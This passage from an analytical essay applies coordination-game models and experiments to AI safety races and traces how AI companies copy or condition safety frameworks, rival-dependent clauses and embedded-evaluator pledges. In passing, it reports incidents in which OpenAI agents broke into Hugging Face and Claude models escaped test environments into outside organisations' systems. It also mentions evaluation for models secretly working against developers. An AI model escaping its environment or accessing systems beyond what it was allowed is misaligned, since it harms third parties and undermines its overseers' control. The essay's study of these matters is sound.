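Communication had an even larger effect. In one game, fewer than 1% of participants cooperated in the first round when they could not talk, compared with 95% when they could chat freely beforehand. With chat, cooperation in later rounds was 80%. Chat left the payoffs unchanged, so a test based only on payoffs could not predict this difference. Talking removed most of the hesitation that van Damme and Carlsson suspected would remain. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters changed the chance of further rounds so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

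In another treatment, a group of four needed only two of its members to cooperate in order to succeed. Participants cooperated less than in the two-player game where both had to, because they also had to work out which two would cooperate and which two could benefit without cooperating. Developers could face the same difficulty with a safety practice that works when only some of them adopt it.

### Whether costly mistakes are rarer

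If best responders are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more, the average-gain test replaces the basin test for them in the long run. The investments in Gill and colleagues' experiment give some indication of whether mistakes follow this pattern.

If a player expects both partners to choose the team task in every remaining round, investing is worthwhile when the increase in value multiplied by the number of rounds left is at least 15. With one round left, for example, the player should invest if the increase is 16 points but not if it is 14. If players were equally likely to make a mistake no matter how many points it would lose them, the investment rate would change only when the increase crossed such a threshold.

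The students were more sensitive to payoffs than predicted. Between neighbouring values of the increase, the share who invested rose by about 19 percentage points where the predicted choice changed, but it also rose by about 12 points where the prediction stayed the same. Investment would rise gradually like this if people made fewer mistakes when more was at stake. But it could also rise gradually without any mistakes if students differed in how much they trusted their partners, and so had different thresholds for investing.

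### A race between human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment using the two-player version of the race that Pham and colleagues later gave to language models. Participants played as companies. Unsafe work again paid more and was faster, but the winner could lose everything because of it, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and the average race lasted about 9.6 rounds. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

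Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, and they expected a participant's choice among gambles in an earlier task to predict Unsafe choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction.

The lack of a difference between 60% and 90% is also a problem for the tests of risk dominance. If players consider only "always Safe" and "always Unsafe", the experiment's payoffs give the tipping points below.

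| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Tipping point | Tests favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | None | Unsafe |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 0.68 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 0.03 | Safe |

At 90% risk, Safe has the higher expected payoff if there is even a 3% chance that the rival always plays Safe, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Inexperience may be one reason, because each person took part in only one race and could not learn from earlier ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, basin size predicted cooperation well after players had completed at least 15 games. Participants in the race could also respond to their rival from round to round, which this comparison of two fixed strategies ignores.

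Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. Its higher rate of Unsafe play is hard to attribute to the lower risk alone, because they collected these data later and 69% of the participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other participant characteristics.

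In exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, Unsafe choices were associated with what happened earlier in the race. In a model that controlled for the player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Participants who began with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, although this association weakened when the model included more of the race's history.

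The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%, and being behind raised them correspondingly. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the participant's first move (p = 0.113). When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slight increase in the odds of an Unsafe choice.

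Even the estimated response to a rival's last move depends partly on the statistical method. The preregistered type of analysis gives each pair its own underlying tendency to be Unsafe. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's move after a participant's own Safe move is less than half as large and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the association may therefore arise because some pairs were more Unsafe than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these associations do not isolate the effect of one move on the next, because a player's last move depends on everything that came before it.

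### Reciprocity or imitation

A reciprocating player copies its rival's last move, while a payoff-copying player copies the action that earned more. If one player is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points in that round and the Safe player earns 0.6. A payoff-copying player would therefore switch from Safe to Unsafe but never from Unsafe to Safe, whereas a reciprocating player would switch in both cases.

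The exploratory results look more like reciprocity. At an average position in the race, participants who had just been Unsafe against a Safe rival were no more likely to choose Unsafe next than participants in pairs where both had been Safe. If they had been copying whoever earned more in the last round, they would have stayed Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also compare the behaviour to tit-for-tat, a form of reciprocity.

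If two developers are both Unsafe, neither rule moves them back to Safe. But reciprocity can preserve Safe once both have adopted it, and it lets a change in one developer's choice influence the other's. Both effects depend on developers being able to observe each other's safety practices, as the participants in the experiment could.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fit an imitation model to the results. Its players have four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting with Safe or Unsafe. Players revise their strategies by pairwise comparison and sometimes switch at random. With a random-switching rate of 0.05, the model fits best at a selection strength of β = 0.01.

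At this β, payoffs have little influence on whom players copy. A player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more (half the prize) 62% of the time, compared with 50% for one that earns the same. Random switches are also much too common for the theory of rare mistakes to apply. In a population of 100, players would make nearly 500 random switches during the 9,900 steps that a neutral takeover takes on average, so the population would usually contain a mixture of strategies.

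The good fit at weak selection is not strong evidence that people imitate in this way. If all four strategies were equally common, half of choices would be Unsafe, because each strategy has a counterpart that swaps Safe and Unsafe. The observed rates were between 56% and 64%, so a model close to random choice can match them. With stronger selection, the model predicts mostly Unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and mostly Safe play at 90%, but participants' choices did not shift this way. Fernández Domingos and Han also set the random-switching rate in advance, so the data do not provide a separate estimate of it. Participants never saw how players in other races had fared, which they would need to know to copy successful strategies across a population.

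### What races between language models can show

Before interpreting their language models' choices as strategy, Pham and colleagues check whether the game and the models' understanding of it are sound. This audit has four stages:

- The game software must calculate progress, payoffs and setbacks correctly.
- The model must recall the rules, keep track of the race and work out results. The main version of this test has 41 questions.
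- The model's choices should stay the same when the wording or the action labels change but the game does not.
- Only then do Pham and colleagues compare the sequence of choices with human behaviour and with the evolutionary model.

Apart from errors in tracking the race, the audit found that giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing how it had to indicate its choice, could alter what it did later. Pham and colleagues cite a similar problem in earlier research on stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, where changing the order of the action labels changed how often language models chose each action.

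Group size had no common effect across the seven models tested. Even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret, because a larger group divides the same income and prize among more players. If everyone plays Safe in a round, each player earns 1 in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* avoids this problem by using the same payoff table for larger groups.

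Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested, and warn against treating a choice labelled "Safe" as a measure of how safe a model is in general. The findings provide even less evidence about AI companies. A company's safety decisions can involve managers, investors and regulators over months or years, while a model chooses an action from a short description of the race. A wording change that affects a model's choice may have no counterpart in a company. Because the models could not copy one another, the races also provide no evidence about how imitation spreads a practice through an industry.

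## How AI developers have responded to one another's safety practices

The conduct of AI companies is more direct evidence than an experiment of how safety practices spread, but it is harder to interpret. A company that adopts a practice after a rival may be copying something that seems to benefit the rival. It may also have judged adoption to be its best response to what rivals are doing, reacted to the same accident or law, or joined an agreement. Under each explanation, companies would differ in when they adopt the practice and what they do if a rival stops.

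| Explanation | When other companies adopt | If a rival later drops the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a practice seen to pay | After an early adopter has visibly done well | They keep it unless the rival then does better |
| Best response | Once enough rivals have adopted it, or seem certain to | They drop it if too few adopters remain |
| Shared cause | At about the same time, whether or not they watch one another | They keep it while the cause lasts |
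| Explicit agreement | Around an agreed date, and mainly if they signed | It depends on the terms |

### The spread of safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and deciding what to do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul.

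Sixteen companies promised in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more joined later. The counts below come mainly from successive editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Date | Companies with a published framework |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 |
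| August 2024 | At least 3 |
| March 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 |
| Early 2026 | 12 |

As many as nine of the 12 frameworks appeared in the seven months around the deadline, and then the count stopped rising. This suggests that the agreement determined when most companies published, since copying alone would not explain why adoption sped up before a summit and then stalled. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the agreement and have not published frameworks. But companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned to publish may have been more willing to sign.

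Not all signatories adopted a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, lists six without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Two more, IBM and Samsung, have published other documents about AI governance or safety but no framework for severe risks. Ten of the 16 original signatories and two of the four that joined later kept their promise to publish a framework.

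The agreement cannot easily explain the first three frameworks, although Google DeepMind may have published its framework in anticipation of it. It also does not explain why the documents resemble one another. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. However, copying a document's structure is different from copying a practice because it is advantageous, and a company that had promised a framework by a certain date had good reason to start from an existing one.

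The details of safety frameworks have spread among developers much less than the general form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic describes a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Either companies do not expect such provisions to benefit them, or they cannot tell whether the provisions work for the companies that have them.

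Regulation now gives developers a reason to keep their safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one, and companies can comply with part of the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires one. These laws drew on frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily, so regulation does not explain why the first companies adopted theirs. But it makes it hard to tell whether companies would now keep their frameworks voluntarily.

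In a more recent possible case of copying, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares this to the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. The change also followed public scrutiny of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could have revised the document because of that scrutiny, without looking at Anthropic's.

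### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, so the clause does not allow a complete switch from Safe to Unsafe.

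Anthropic already had a similar clause. Its first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's risk thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By December 2025, Google DeepMind had also changed its framework so that it could justify releasing a model if the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. The three companies may have copied the idea from one another or responded separately to the same competition. Stelling and colleagues warn that such provisions make standards interdependent, because a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the others.

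In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It described pausing as a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

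The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
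- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay until it can.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

The first commitment resembles the far-ahead developer in the race model, which can be Safe whatever its rivals do. The second has the structure of the stag hunt in which everyone must cooperate, since one unsafe competitor releases Anthropic from the obligation to delay. The third is close to imitation, but Anthropic would copy what reduces risk at a reasonable cost, which may not be what earns a rival the most.

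The second commitment also resembles the pledge that binds only if everyone signs, which has no tipping point. But the signatories commit at the same time, whereas Anthropic waits for evidence that its competitors already have strong safeguards. If every company waited like this, none would have to go first.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision of the policy, says that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others did not keep similar ones. Williams and Freund say that the revision changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and weaken them if rivals fell short. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters because, in a coordination game, a different starting point could lead to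 a different outcome even if payoffs stay the same. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and still says that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

These clauses are evidence that companies see their choices as linked, but they are weaker evidence about payoffs. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which is different from claiming that Anthropic would lose money. In the July version, Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue development without strong safeguards, has not yet happened.

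Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's next major change seems to have tightened its safety practices instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring accompanied the rewrite and added about 20% in computing overhead. The July incident could have outweighed any effect of Anthropic's revision, so this change doesn't clearly show whether OpenAI follows Anthropic.

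### The pledges of September 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, and both had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This was an explicit agreement, so neither company had to open its models to a rival without getting the same in return.

The exchange of September 2026 is harder to classify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Altman may have been copying an announcement that seemed likely to win approval. He cannot have been copying a practice he had seen succeed, because embedded evaluation at this level of access had no track record.

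The order of events fits best response, since Altman was answering Anthropic's pledge. But both companies had also just had serious incidents, so each had a reason to bring in outsiders even if the other had not. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had already examined the Hugging Face attack.

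On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). This is a weaker standard than giving evaluators employee-level access.

Anthropic chose Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In early October, Anthropic had still not decided what its evaluators could see or how they would report.

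Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports.

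OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

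In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, can speak only to certain employees, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. If OpenAI signed them to fulfill the accord, the accord may have given it an easier standard than the one Anthropic had set.

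Later events could help distinguish between these explanations. If the accord drives adoption, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI should also appoint evaluators. If OpenAI is responding to Anthropic, its terms should become more or less generous as Anthropic's do. If the summer's incidents are the main cause, both companies may lose interest as public attention fades, whatever the other does.

### Prisoner's dilemma or private benefit

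Some of this conduct fits the view that safety is a prisoner's dilemma. A company in such a dilemma would want a reputation for playing Safe without having to play Safe, so it would make vague promises and keep them loosely. Stelling and colleagues find that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards with a statement that it might give those teams unredacted documents. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that, without regulation, no company can slow down alone.

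The opposite view is that safety benefits a company even if its rivals do nothing, because it can prevent accidents and build a reputation that helps with recruitment and relations with regulators. Anthropic published its framework when no rival had one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to do the same, although it acted after a damaging incident and under the threat of regulation.

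Neither view fits every practice. Companies adopt some practices alone, which would be hard to explain if safety never paid off privately. They also write clauses that let them relax safeguards when rivals are careless, which they would not need if it always did. The difference may depend on how demanding the practice is. Publishing a framework demands little at first, because most of its requirements apply only when a model reaches a risk threshold. As those requirements came closer to applying, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards as a unilateral commitment and made the most demanding future ones, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, a recommendation for the whole industry. Only these most demanding practices are likely to be coordination games, and some of them could still be prisoner's dilemmas.

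### What outsiders cannot measure

Calculating a, b and c for three developers requires knowing what a company earns from Safe and from Unsafe when zero, one or two of its rivals choose Safe. A company is in only one of these six situations at a time, and technology and demand change before it reaches another. In the stag hunt, h depends on the ratio between a practice's cost and its benefit. OpenAI's 20% overhead is a rare figure for the cost, but there is no matching figure for the benefit.

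The share of Safe developers depends on which companies count as players and what counts as adoption. All five companies that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier have a safety framework, but only 60% of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments do. METR counted 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025, but the count falls to eight if adoption requires publishing conditions for halting development. The tipping point is even harder to identify. The number of frameworks has held steady since early 2025, which could mean that adoption passed the tipping point, that the law now sustains adoption, or that there was never a tipping point for publishing a framework.

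A company's written policy may also differ from what it does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on its evaluations, although it had committed to sharing such results. Conversely, a company with few public commitments may have strong internal safeguards. In the models, developers can see a rival's action and the resulting payoff. Real companies may be copying a rival's announcement without knowing whether the rival has carried it out.

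This also makes conditional commitments hard to apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals have strong safeguards, and it has promised to match them only if it has strong evidence that they do. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that evidence, but only if they can examine a company's safeguards and publish what they find. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not allow it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones rivals most need to know about.
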